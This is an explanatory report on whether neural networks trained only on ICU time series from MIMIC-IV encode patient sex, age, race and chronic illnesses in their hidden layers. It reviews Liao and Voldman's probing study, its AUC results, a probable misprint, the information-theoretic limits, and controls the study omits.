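# Whether models trained only on ICU time series encode sex, age and comorbidities in their hidden layers

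## ICU records, patient attributes and how hidden layers are read

An intensive care unit (ICU) records a patient's vital signs, blood tests and treatments around the clock, and researchers use these records to train neural networks that predict death or organ failure. Developers often give the networks only the measurements and leave out static attributes, which are facts that stay fixed for the whole hospital stay, such as sex, age, recorded race and chronic illness. The networks may still compute something equivalent to those facts.

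A neural network can be trained to estimate the probability that a patient will die in hospital from 48 hours of heart rates, blood tests and treatments, without ever receiving the patient's sex. Between input and output, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called its hidden representation. In *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* (2024), Wei Liao and Joel Voldman, two engineers at MIT, tested whether they could infer 18 patient attributes, including sex, from these numbers alone. They used nine networks and could tell men from women far better than chance with every one.

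### The record as a table

A neural network receives an ICU stay as a table with a row for each point in time and a column for each variable. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, write the stay of patient *i* as a matrix X*ᵢ* with T*ᵢ* rows and D columns, plus a list of measurement times h*ᵢ* and a separate vector p*ᵢ* for the demographics, which do not change during the stay. Their network takes all three as input. Developers can therefore choose to leave out p*ᵢ*, and the networks this report considers work from X*ᵢ* without it.

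Liao and Voldman (2023), in *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation*, describe software that converts hospital records into hourly tables. It collects 92 laboratory results and vital signs and 16 treatments, for 108 columns in all, and combines the readings within each hour into one value. In their Boston data, staff recorded heart rate every 1.07 hours on average, but troponin-T, a blood marker of heart damage, only every 131 hours. The software discards impossible values, such as a heart rate of 780, fills the gaps with estimates, and by default adds a flag showing whether each numerical value was measured or filled in. A treatment column holds a 1 for every hour in which the treatment, such as ventilation, was running, and a 0 otherwise. The finished table therefore reflects the patient's physiology, the treatments staff chose to give and, if a researcher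 keeps the flags, what staff chose to measure.

Age, sex, ethnicity and chronic illnesses go into a separate static table. A researcher can withhold that table from the network and later use it as labels to check whether the hidden layers encode those attributes.

The records come from two public databases. One of them, MIMIC-IV, covers a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It combines data from the ICU's bedside charting system with hospital-wide tables of laboratory results, prescriptions and billing. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 73,181 ICU stays between 2008 and 2019. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024) runs to 2022 and has 94,458 stays by 65,366 people.

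The other database, eICU, covers many more hospitals over a shorter period. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes 200,859 stays from 2014 and 2015 in 335 units at 208 US hospitals, all of which used a Philips remote-monitoring service. Nurses chart in a flowsheet, usually hourly, and bedside monitors add five-minute medians that no one checks. The Boston hospital did not use the service, so a result that holds in both databases is unlikely to come from one hospital's habits. Liao and Voldman kept adults who stayed between one and ten days, which left 38,766 stays in MIMIC-IV and 126,448 in eICU.

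The curators of both databases removed names, addresses, true dates and the other identifiers on the list in US health privacy law. They left in sex, recorded race and age, with everyone over 89 in one group. (MIMIC-IV's field is strictly "administrative gender", which Liao and Voldman treat as biological sex.)

Labels for comorbidities, the illnesses recorded alongside the reason for admission, call for more caution than labels for sex or age. In MIMIC-IV they come from billing, for which trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 codes per hospital stay from the International Classification of Diseases. If a patient has diabetes but the coders don't record it, the patient is labelled as not having it. In eICU, clinicians pick active problems from structured lists, and most entries map to a code. "Diabetes mellitus" with no type given doesn't, so a search by code will miss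 it.

The METRE software derives 17 yes-or-no conditions from these codes, and the 2024 study uses 15, including heart failure, renal disease, dementia and severe liver disease. The list largely follows the Charlson index, a standard measure of how ill a patient already is. *The predictive value of ICD-10 diagnostic coding* reports that the index was built from the charts of 604 patients who were in one US hospital in 1984, with conditions chosen and weighted by their influence on mortality within a year. A network that predicts death may therefore encode traces of these illnesses simply because they affect mortality.

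### Two clinical tasks and three kinds of network

The base model is the network that researchers first train on a clinical task and later examine. Liao and Voldman trained theirs on one of two tasks. For in-hospital mortality, the network receives 48 hours of data and makes a single yes-or-no prediction for each stay about whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. A six-hour gap follows the 48 hours to keep the network from relying on signs that the patient is already dying. About 9% of the patients in their main MIMIC-IV group died.

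The other task is to forecast the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which clinicians use to follow how badly a patient's organs are failing. It assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. Every hour, the network predicts the score 24 hours ahead, so at hour 10 it uses hours 1 to 10 to predict the score for hour 34. One might expect the two tasks to leave different information in the hidden layers, because the network learns from a single death label per patient in one and from repeated scores covering several organs in the other.

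For each task they trained three common designs.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the table one hour at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers. At each hour, learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new row to add. Liao and Voldman stacked three such layers, each producing 512 numbers per hour, and used the last layer's output as the hidden representation.

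A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides short learned filters along the time axis. Each filter combines the values from a few hours into one new value. The filters are stacked in blocks (four here), so later blocks draw on longer stretches of the stay. The filters are causal, meaning that the value for an hour depends only on that hour and earlier ones.

A transformer compares the hours of the stay with one another instead of using a running memory or a sliding filter. It computes a weight for each pair of hours, then rebuilds each hour's row as a weighted mixture of the rows. The version here does this in two layers, with eight sets of weights in parallel, and represents each hour with 256 numbers.

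In every design, the hidden layers output another table with a row for each hour, but with learned features in place of the named variables. A final layer turns those features into a prediction. The new table can be larger than the original. Forty-eight hours of 108 variables make 5,184 numbers, while the last LSTM layer produces 24,576 for the same patient, so the size of that layer does not force the network to discard information.

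The features in a hidden layer have no stated meaning, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, which studies networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. Nobody can look up the feature for race in such a network's last hidden layer, so researchers have to test indirectly whether the layer encodes it.

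### Probing a hidden layer

The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the hidden representation. It goes like this.

1. Train the base model on its clinical task, using the time series alone.
2. Freeze it, so that none of its weights can change from here on.
3. Run each patient's table through the frozen network and save the numbers that come out of the chosen hidden layer (its activations).
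4. Train the probe to predict the attribute from the saved activations. Liao and Voldman's probe has two layers, with 128 outputs and then 2, one for each answer.
5. Score the probe on held-out patients, whose data played no part in training either the base model or the probe.

The base model's weights are frozen in step 4 because training them on sex labels would teach the network about sex, and a good score would then not show what the network had encoded beforehand. The probe is tested on held-out patients because a classifier can memorise individuals. Glocker and colleagues therefore kept all of a person's X-rays on the same side of the split. ICU data also need to be split by patient, since MIMIC-IV has an average of almost 1.5 stays per patient. Liao and Voldman used the same test set for both stages, so the cases used to score the probe were also new to the base model.

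Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen patient with the attribute a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose a probe for female sex scores three women at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two men at 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in five of the six possible woman–man pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

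AUC suits rare conditions. If 5% of patients have severe liver disease, a classifier that predicts "no" for every patient is right 95% of the time, yet its AUC is 0.5. However, AUC measures how well the probe ranks patients, not how many it would classify correctly at a given cut-off.

A probe's AUC means little on its own. Glocker and colleagues probed the features of an untrained network with random weights and could still predict race from chest X-rays, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75 depending on the racial group. Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs gave AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, nearly the same as the 0.78 to 0.80 from a network trained to detect disease. A good part of the information about race in the X-rays therefore reached the features regardless of what the network had learned.

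For this reason Liao and Voldman also trained classifiers to predict each attribute directly from the original table, as a raw-series control. The base model computes its hidden layers only from the table, so they cannot contain anything about sex that the table lacks. The control estimates how much information the table contains. Suppose a probe reaches 0.80. If the control also reaches 0.80, the hidden layers retain about as much as a classifier could find in the measurements. If the control reaches 0.95, the network has lost a fair amount of that information, or at least stored it in a form that a small probe cannot easily read. Neither result would show whether the network uses the attribute in its predictions, which requires other kinds of experiment.

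### Where the question came from

Research on medical images led to the suspicion that clinical data contain more information about patients than is apparent. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. In a British test group, their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with about seven years for guessing the mean age for everyone. The research group had not previously thought that sex and age could be measured from a retinal image.

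Predicting race from medical images caused more alarm. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 from chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans, and 0.81 from mammograms. Radiologists had generally thought this nearly impossible. The obvious explanations accounted for little of the result, since body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays gave at most 0.61. However, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart but did much worse on race, which they seemed to predict from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

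In those experiments, the researchers trained networks to predict the attribute. The preprint of the race study, *Reading Race* (2021) by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, went on to examine hidden layers. According to Glocker and colleagues, the team froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The new layer could predict race, and the team concluded that disease models were likely to learn racial cues and use them in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues accepted the result but disputed the conclusion, arguing that a feature can be useful for two unrelated tasks.

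It was much less clear that heart rates or sodium levels would reveal as much about a patient as an image, which at least shows the body. The nearest precedent in ICU data covered only race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, first posted as a preprint in 2022, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used four vital signs to distinguish Black from White patients in eICU with an AUC of 0.74. They did not test for sex, age or chronic illness, and they worked from the measurements themselves rather than the hidden layers of networks trained for some other purpose.

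## The main experiment: reading 18 attributes from nine trained models

Liao and Voldman tested 18 attributes using 108 variables, whereas Velichkovska's group had tested one attribute using four vital signs. They posted the study as a preprint on 20 September 2023 and revised it that November, and PLOS Digital Health published the final version on 21 October 2024. Later tests have supported the study's result in some settings and failed to reproduce it in others.

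The study grew out of a project on sepsis, the body's extreme and often fatal response to an infection. Liao's MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Sepsis Prognosis* (May 2024), first describes models that forecast a sepsis patient's clinical score and then discusses what such models encode about the patient. This is probably why the study includes a separate group of sepsis patients and why one of its two tasks is to forecast organ failure.

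### Patients and tasks

The general cohort is the 38,766 MIMIC-IV stays that lasted 24 to 240 hours. Women account for 43.4% of them, and the mean age is 65.1 years.

The Sepsis-3 cohort, named after a 2016 consensus definition of sepsis, is a subset of the general cohort. It includes about 18,300 stays in which the patient had a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2 at some point (the paper lists 18,327 stays in its summary table and 18,329 in its methods). These patients are similar to the general cohort in age and sex but sicker. Death occurred in 13.7% of their stays, compared with 9.2% in the general cohort, and their average SOFA score is 20.8% higher.

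Liao and Voldman trained networks to predict mortality on the general cohort only, and to forecast SOFA scores on each cohort separately. They trained three architectures in each of these three settings, which gave nine base models. Every network received the same 108 hourly variables and no static attributes.

The mortality networks learned from fewer patients than the general cohort contains, because they needed 48 hours of data plus the six-hour gap, which excluded stays shorter than 54 hours. Most ICU stays are short, and about two-thirds of the cohort left within three days. Liao and Voldman (2023) applied nearly the same rule to the same cohort when testing their extraction software in *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care Research*, and kept 18,815 stays. The mortality networks therefore probably had about as many patients as the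 sepsis networks, which matters when comparing the two.

### The nine base models

The networks are tiny by 2026 standards. The LSTM has roughly 5.5 million adjustable weights, and the transformer has about 1.6 million. Each transformer layer contains an inner network of 1,024 units. The TCN's blocks produce 256 features per hour, and two layers of 128 units each follow them.

Training differed by task only in how it penalised errors. The mortality networks used cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the true outcome falls. The SOFA networks used the squared difference between the forecast and true scores at every hour of the stay.

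| Task and patients | Measure | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, general cohort | AUC (higher is better) | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.890 |
| SOFA, general cohort | Error in points (lower is better) | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| SOFA, Sepsis-3 cohort | Error in points (lower is better) | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

The error here is the root mean square error, the typical distance between forecast and truth with extra weight on large misses. Liao and Voldman consider an error between 1 and 2 points reasonable because clinical guidelines usually work with differences of about 2 points. That standard is lenient, since more than half of the scores in the general cohort lie between 0 and 4. They also report no simple baseline for comparison, such as repeating the patient's current score.

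The mortality results are easier to compare with earlier work. In the METRE paper, Liao and Voldman got an AUC of 0.868 from logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and 0.869 from an LSTM. The new networks do slightly better. They are ordinary, competent clinical models, and the experiment's result would mean less if it came from networks that nobody would use.

The three architectures perform about equally well within each setting, with overlapping 95% intervals. Any differences in what a probe can read from them are therefore unlikely to come from one network being much better at its clinical task.

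### Which layer, and what the probe receives

Liao and Voldman read the transformer at the end of its stack of layers, called the encoder, as they did with the LSTM. A diagram of the network shows where they read the TCN.

In both the LSTM and the transformer, the output layer computes the clinical prediction as a weighted sum of these activations, so the probe uses the same numbers as the prediction. If the probe can recover sex from them, information about sex has passed through every stage of the network up to the output layer. That information need not affect the prediction, though. A SOFA forecast is a single weighted sum of 512 LSTM features, and those features can contain a great deal of information that doesn't change that sum.

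Both layers of the probe are fully connected, meaning that each number a layer produces is a weighted sum of all the numbers it receives. Such networks usually have a simple nonlinear function between the layers, which lets them detect combinations of features that no single weighted sum would pick up. With such a function, a high AUC shows that a small classifier can extract the attribute, but not that the probed model stores it in a simple form, such as one feature that is high for women and low for men.

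The paper does not describe how the hourly rows of a hidden representation are turned into one vector for the probe, which gives a single answer per stay. A probe that receives all 48 hours has far more information than one that receives only the last hour or an average.

Liao and Voldman trained a probe for each attribute on each network, which makes 162 combinations, plus a raw-series control for each attribute.

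### Eighteen yes-or-no questions

Three of the 18 targets are demographic: sex, age and race. The other 15 are illnesses:

- **Heart and blood vessels:** myocardial infarction, congestive heart failure, peripheral vascular disease, cerebrovascular disease
- **Liver, kidneys and digestion:** mild liver disease, severe liver disease, renal disease, peptic ulcer disease
- **Cancer:** malignant cancer, metastatic solid tumour
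- **Other:** diabetes, dementia, chronic pulmonary disease, rheumatic disease, paraplegia

The probe is a binary classifier, so Liao and Voldman had to turn each attribute into two classes. Every MIMIC-IV record already lists sex as one of two values.

The experiment split age at the median, 67, so patients aged 66 and 68 fall into opposite classes, while patients aged 25 and 66 share one. The resulting AUC combines pairs that are very easy to tell apart, such as a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old, with pairs that are nearly impossible. It cannot be converted into an error in years, like the 3.3 years that Poplin and colleagues reported for retinal photographs. A probe could score well on this test even if the hidden layers encoded age only roughly.

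For race, Liao and Voldman kept only the two largest groups, White patients with 26,271 stays and Black patients with 3,384. They left out the other 9,111 stays, nearly a quarter of the cohort, which belong to Hispanic, Asian and Native American patients and to a large "other or unknown" category. They give the imbalance as their reason (Hispanic patients account for only 3.4% of stays) and call the binary versions of sex, age and race an over-simplification. The race result therefore covers only how well a probe can tell Black from White patients in one Boston hospital.

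The illness labels were already binary. A footnote defines the diabetes label as diabetes without complications. Coding schemes of this type usually count diabetes with complications separately. If this one does, some patients labelled "no" may have diabetes, such as those whose diabetes has damaged their kidneys.

### What the probes recovered

The main results cover seven of the 18 attributes. All values are AUCs on held-out MIMIC-IV patients, and the columns are ordered from highest to lowest average.

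| Base model | Severe liver disease | Renal disease | Age | Sex | Heart failure | Diabetes | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mortality, general** | | | | | | | |
| LSTM | 0.932 | 0.907 | 0.860 | 0.832 | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| TCN | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.827 | 0.816 | 0.802 | 0.798 |
| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.810 |
| **SOFA, general** | | | | | | | |
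| LSTM | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.789 |
| TCN | 0.934 | 0.915 | 0.862 | 0.840 | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.807 |
| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.916 | 0.860 | 0.844 | 0.833* | 0.809 | 0.807 |
| **SOFA, Sepsis-3** | | | | | | | |
| LSTM | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.845 | 0.826 | 0.797 | 0.765 | 0.767 |
| TCN | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| Transformer | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.778 |

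*Almost certainly a reporting slip; see below.

All 63 of these numbers are far above 0.5. Even at the lowest, 0.765 for diabetes in the sepsis LSTM, the probe ranks a diabetic above a non-diabetic about three times out of four.

At the probe's score of 0.85 for sex, a sensible cut-off would classify about 77% of patients correctly if the scores follow bell curves of equal width for men and women. Calling everyone male would be correct for 57%. The probe therefore recovers a good deal about sex, but would still misclassify nearly one patient in four.

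The study's abstract reports AUCs of 0.851 for sex, 0.869 for age and 0.810 for race. These are the highest results among the nine models, and all three come from the mortality transformer. The medians are 0.831, 0.857 and 0.798. The introduction also overstates the results by describing the AUCs from hidden layers as well above 0.8, when 12 of the 63 are below 0.8, nearly all of them for race or diabetes.

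The paper reports the AUCs for the other 11 illnesses in supplementary tables and states in general terms that all 18 attributes could be predicted. It doesn't explain why these four illnesses are in the main table. Two of them, renal disease and severe liver disease, affect organs whose function the ICU measures with routine blood tests, so their AUCs are a poor guide to what a probe could recover about illnesses such as dementia or peptic ulcer.

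### A misprint and some narrow intervals

The heart-failure AUC for the SOFA transformer on the general cohort cannot be right as printed, because 0.833 lies outside its own 95% interval of 0.815 to 0.823. The preprint, *Learning Patient Static Information from Time-series EHR* (Liao and Voldman, 2023), has the same mismatch. The raw-series control for heart failure is also 0.833, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong row. The comparisons below use the middle of the interval, 0.819, which would fit well with the neighbouring 0.817 and 0.822. This choice does not affect any important conclusion, but the printed value would suggest that this one network had lost nothing compared with the raw-series control.

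The intervals look too narrow. For sex in the mortality transformer, the interval runs from 0.847 to 0.854, or about ±0.004. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives roughly that width for a test on all 38,766 stays, but the test set was only a part of them. If Liao and Voldman held out a fifth, as they did in the METRE paper, the interval for sex in the general cohort should be closer to ±0.009. For race in the sepsis cohort, it should be about ±0.03, because fewer than 300 of the test stays would belong to Black patients. Elsewhere in the same study, the intervals for sex are about ±0.027 for an autoencoder meant to separate out these attributes.

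Even an error of 0.03 would leave every AUC far above chance, so the basic finding would still hold. Comparisons between networks are less certain, because a single difference of 0.01 could easily be noise. A pattern deserves attention only if it recurs across several attributes or architectures.

### Patterns across attributes, architectures, tasks and cohorts

In all nine networks, severe liver disease has the highest AUC, followed by renal disease, age and sex. Race has the lowest AUC in six networks and diabetes in the other three, with heart failure usually just above them. A probe's AUC depends much more on the attribute than on the network. Averaged over the nine networks, AUC is 0.930 for severe liver disease and 0.793 for race, a gap of 0.137, whereas no attribute's AUC varies by more than 0.05 between networks.

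Architecture makes a small difference. The transformer has the highest AUC in 15 of the 21 comparisons (seven attributes in three settings) and ties for it in two more, but its lead over the LSTM averages only 0.01. A larger hidden layer does not explain the lead, since the transformer has 256 features per hour and the LSTM has 512. Performance on the clinical task does not explain it either, because the transformer's probes did well both when it was the best of the three models at predicting mortality and when it had the largest SOFA error on the general cohort. The lead is smaller among the sepsis patients, where the transformer has the lowest AUC of the three for severe liver disease.

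The clinical task matters even less, which is more surprising because the two tasks train a network so differently. On the general cohort, the average AUCs for the two tasks differ by less than 0.003 for sex, age, race, heart failure and severe liver disease. The exceptions are diabetes, whose AUC is 0.011 higher in the mortality networks, and renal disease, whose AUC is 0.010 higher in the SOFA networks.

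All three SOFA networks beat all three mortality networks on the renal attribute. The SOFA score includes the kidneys, but that may not explain the result, because the score also includes the liver and the SOFA networks show no such advantage on severe liver disease.

Such close agreement suggests that much of the information about patients passes through the network whatever its task, rather than being learned specifically from training on death or organ failure. Glocker and colleagues found something similar for race in chest X-rays, where even a network with random weights preserved a good part of the information. Comparing the trained models with an untrained LSTM or transformer would have tested this directly, but Liao and Voldman report no such comparison.

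The AUC is lower in the SOFA networks trained only on patients with sepsis (the Sepsis-3 cohort) than in those trained on the general cohort, for all 21 combinations of attribute and architecture. The average drop is about 0.01 for sex and age, 0.014 for severe liver disease, 0.015 for heart failure, and between 0.02 and 0.03 for renal disease, diabetes and race.

The sepsis cohort is less than half the size of the general one, but this may not fully explain the drop in AUC. The mortality networks probably had a similar number of stays, and their AUCs did not fall. If their probes learned from those same stays, differences between the patients must also have contributed. Everyone in the sepsis cohort has a suspected infection and at least some organ failure, which makes them more alike. Acute illness may also hide the milder, steadier abnormalities that distinguish a person with diabetes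 or chronic kidney disease from one without. This is only a guess. Training the same networks on a random half of the general cohort would separate the effect of cohort size from that of the patients, but the study does not include that experiment.

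## Comparing the hidden layers with the raw series

Liao and Voldman's raw-series controls, trained on the original 108 hourly variables, reached AUCs of 0.857 for sex, 0.876 for age, 0.833 for race, 0.833 for heart failure, 0.831 for diabetes, 0.923 for renal disease and 0.946 for severe liver disease. No probe beat its control. The gaps in AUC ranged from 0.005, for severe liver disease in two of the transformers, to 0.066, for race and diabetes in the sepsis LSTM.

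### How much of the signal survives

The retained share puts these gaps on a common scale. It is not a measure from the paper. It subtracts 0.5, the AUC of guessing, from both results and then divides:

retained share = (probe AUC − 0.5) / (control AUC − 0.5)

By this measure, the mortality transformer retains about 98% of the signal for sex (0.351/0.357). The sepsis LSTM retains about 80% of the signal for diabetes (0.265/0.331), the lowest of the 63 values. Without the subtraction of 0.5, a probe that guessed at random would seem to retain 58% of the signal for sex (0.5/0.857).

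The table shows the average retained share for each attribute, with the lowest and highest single network in parentheses.

| Attribute | Control AUC | Six networks trained on the general cohort | Three networks trained on sepsis patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe liver disease | 0.946 | 97% (95–99) | 94% (93–95) |
| Renal disease | 0.923 | 97% (95–98) | 93% (92–94) |
| Age | 0.876 | 96% (95–98) | 93% (92–94) |
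| Sex | 0.857 | 94% (92–98) | 92% (90–93) |
| Heart failure | 0.833 | 94% (90–97) | 90% (89–91) |
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 92% (88–95) | 83% (80–86) |
| Race | 0.833 | 91% (87–93) | 83% (80–84) |

The networks trained on the general cohort retain 94% of the signal on average. Race, diabetes and heart failure are about equally hard to predict from the raw table, but the hidden layers keep slightly more of the signal for heart failure. This may be because heart failure is more directly related to death and organ failure, though a difference of two or three points is too small to draw conclusions from.

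The retained share measures how much of the control's advantage over guessing the probe keeps. It is not strictly a share of information, because AUC is compressed near 1. If a classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in the two groups, its AUC determines the distance between their means in standard deviations. On that scale, the general-cohort networks keep about 94% of the control's separation for severe liver disease, renal disease and age, 92% for sex and 88% for race. For diabetes in the sepsis LSTM, the retained share falls from 80% to 75%.

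The sepsis column needs more caution than the other because Liao and Voldman use a single row of control AUCs for both cohorts. Sepsis patients resemble one another more than ICU patients in general do, so a control trained and tested only on them might well score lower. If its AUC for diabetes were 0.80 instead of 0.831, the sepsis LSTM's retained share would rise from 80% to 88%. The drop from 94% to 90% in the average retained share could therefore be due entirely to the control. The mortality networks have a milder version of the same problem because they were trained only on the longer stays.

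### A hidden layer cannot add information

In one respect the result was a foregone conclusion, because the hidden representation of a frozen network is a fixed function of the table.

Information theory measures what one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information, the amount by which knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The data processing inequality is a theorem about what happens to this amount when a function *t* transforms the data *X*. For any attribute *Y*,

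I(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

Here *X* is the table of measurements, *t*(*X*) is the hidden representation and *Y* is a patient attribute such as sex. The hidden representation can contain no more information about *Y* than the table does.

A similar limit applies to AUC. The frozen network and a probe on its hidden layer together form a classifier that takes the table as input. The best possible classifier for the table must therefore do at least as well as the best possible probe.

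### Why a probe can still beat the control

Liao and Voldman write that the original series gave the highest AUC "as expected". The data processing inequality does not guarantee this, because it holds for the best possible classifiers, not necessarily for classifiers of a particular design trained on a limited number of patients.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains all the information in the plain text, since unlimited computing power could decode it, but in practice an eavesdropper can learn almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message makes it far more useful without adding information in the classical sense.

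They turn this into a definition. Let V be the set of classifiers one is able or willing to use. The information about *Y* that V can extract from *X* is

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

H_V(*Y*) is the smallest average prediction error that any classifier in V can achieve without seeing *X*, and H_V(*Y* | *X*) is the smallest with *X*. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true answer. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds, but with a smaller V, processing the data can increase the usable information.

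Suppose that heart rate and blood pressure tend to be both above average or both below average in one group of patients, while in another group one tends to be high when the other is low. No weighted sum of the two values separates these groups. A hidden layer that multiplies the two deviations from average would produce a positive number for the first group and a negative number for the second, so a simple threshold could separate them. The product contains less information than the original pair, since it no longer shows which value was high. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about language data, where good features often hold more usable information than the raw text without violating the data processing inequality. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a representation can also contain a great deal of information about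 an attribute in such a tangled form that a given classifier can use little of it.

In recent work on heart signals, probes have matched or beaten their controls. *BCG-FM* (2026) describes a network pretrained on ballistocardiograms, which record the tiny movements the body makes with each heartbeat. A linear probe on its frozen features predicted age with an average error of 3.80 years, compared with 4.41 years for the same network trained from scratch on labelled recordings. With only 500 labelled users, the pretrained features also outperformed the network trained from scratch on 3,372.

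*Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) reports a comparison closer to Liao and Voldman's. The frozen features of seven networks pretrained on electrocardiograms (ECGs) predicted sex with AUCs of 0.872 to 0.920, compared with 0.919 for a network trained directly on the signal. The retained shares therefore run from 89% to just over 100%. For age, none of the seven quite matched direct training. All but one of the seven were pretrained on unlabelled signals, which favours preserving general features more than training only to predict death does. The exception, ECGFounder, was pretrained on diagnostic labels and had the lowest AUC for sex. Even so, the retained shares for sex cover about the same range as those of the ICU networks.

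The retained share is a ratio of two underestimates. It is too low if the small probe misses information in the hidden layer, and too high if a mediocre control misses information in the raw series. If a better classifier could reach 0.90 for sex from the raw series, the mortality transformer's share would fall from 98% to 88%. Liao and Voldman say little about how they designed the control, so a better classifier may be possible.

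### What a small gap can mean

A retained share of 98% may mean only that the network never discarded the information about sex in the raw series, not that it learned to recognise sex.

The hidden layers are large enough to hold the information in the raw series, with 256 or 512 numbers per hour against 108 inputs. If a single layer multiplies the 108 inputs by random weights to produce 256 outputs, anyone who knows the weights can recover the inputs exactly, because there are 256 equations and only 108 unknowns. Real networks also squash or cut off some values between layers, which can destroy some of the detail.

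Training gives a network little reason to discard the information. The penalty depends only on the forecast, so a feature that leaves the forecast unchanged costs nothing. A standard transformer layer also adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which gives the original values an easy route to the end of the network. This may help explain why the mortality transformer has an average retained share of 97%, compared with 94% for the LSTM and 93% for the TCN. (The TCN spoils the story somewhat, since networks of that kind usually have a similar shortcut.)

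A small gap would also appear if the network had learned to compute something close to sex or age because doing so improves the forecast. A patient's age helps predict death, and a network might estimate it from kidney function, blood pressure and other clues. The retained share alone is not enough to distinguish this case from one in which the information merely passes through the network.

### Four missing controls

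Liao and Voldman could have narrowed down the possibilities with four further tests. None needs new patients, and three need no new base model.

One control trains the same probe on the hidden layer of an untrained network, which has the same shape but random weights. If the probe reached 0.84 for sex in an untrained transformer, the 0.851 from the mortality transformer would be almost no evidence of what the network learned from training on mortality. If the untrained network gave only 0.65, training must have made sex easier to extract. If it gave more than the trained one, training had discarded some of the signal. The control matters less for someone worried about disclosing hidden representations, because a representation that reveals sex is a problem wherever the signal came from.

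Glocker and colleagues ran this test on chest X-rays, and other researchers have since run it on clinical signals. In *Position*, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained ECG networks with one with random weights. They trained linear probes on each network to detect rhythm disorders and structural heart disease, estimate pressures and flows in the heart, and forecast later illness. On many of these tasks, the random network matched the best pretrained ones. Pretraining used 800,035 ECGs from MIMIC-IV, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result.

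Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, found much the same for time series in general. They took seven pretrained networks, made five copies of each with random weights, and tested the frozen features on up to 27 public datasets. Average accuracy was 68.9% with pretraining and 66.4% without. The random copies did better in 53 of 183 comparisons, and only one of the seven pretrained networks had a clear advantage over its random copies after correction for multiple testing.

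Neither study tried to predict sex, age or race, and neither used ICU tables, but they make it quite plausible that an untrained LSTM would score well on Liao and Voldman's attributes. The untrained control can also change how to interpret a finding about demographic groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found a significant difference in false alarms between racial groups in all 13 models built on a random network. The typical difference was 0.093, about the same as in models built on pretrained networks, so pretraining is unlikely to have been its main source.

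A flexible probe can learn things that the base model never meaningfully encoded. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed training the probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. In language, for example, one might assign each distinct word a random category and train the probe to predict it. Only the probe itself can learn such a task, so a high score suggests that it may have learned the real task by itself too. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

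Simply shuffling the sex labels among all ICU patients would reveal little. A probe would have nothing to learn that carries over to new patients, so its AUC should be close to 0.5 however flexible it is. A higher AUC would indicate an error in the experiment, but an AUC of 0.5 would not rule much out. Hewitt and Liang's version of this test works because the same words recur in the training and test data.

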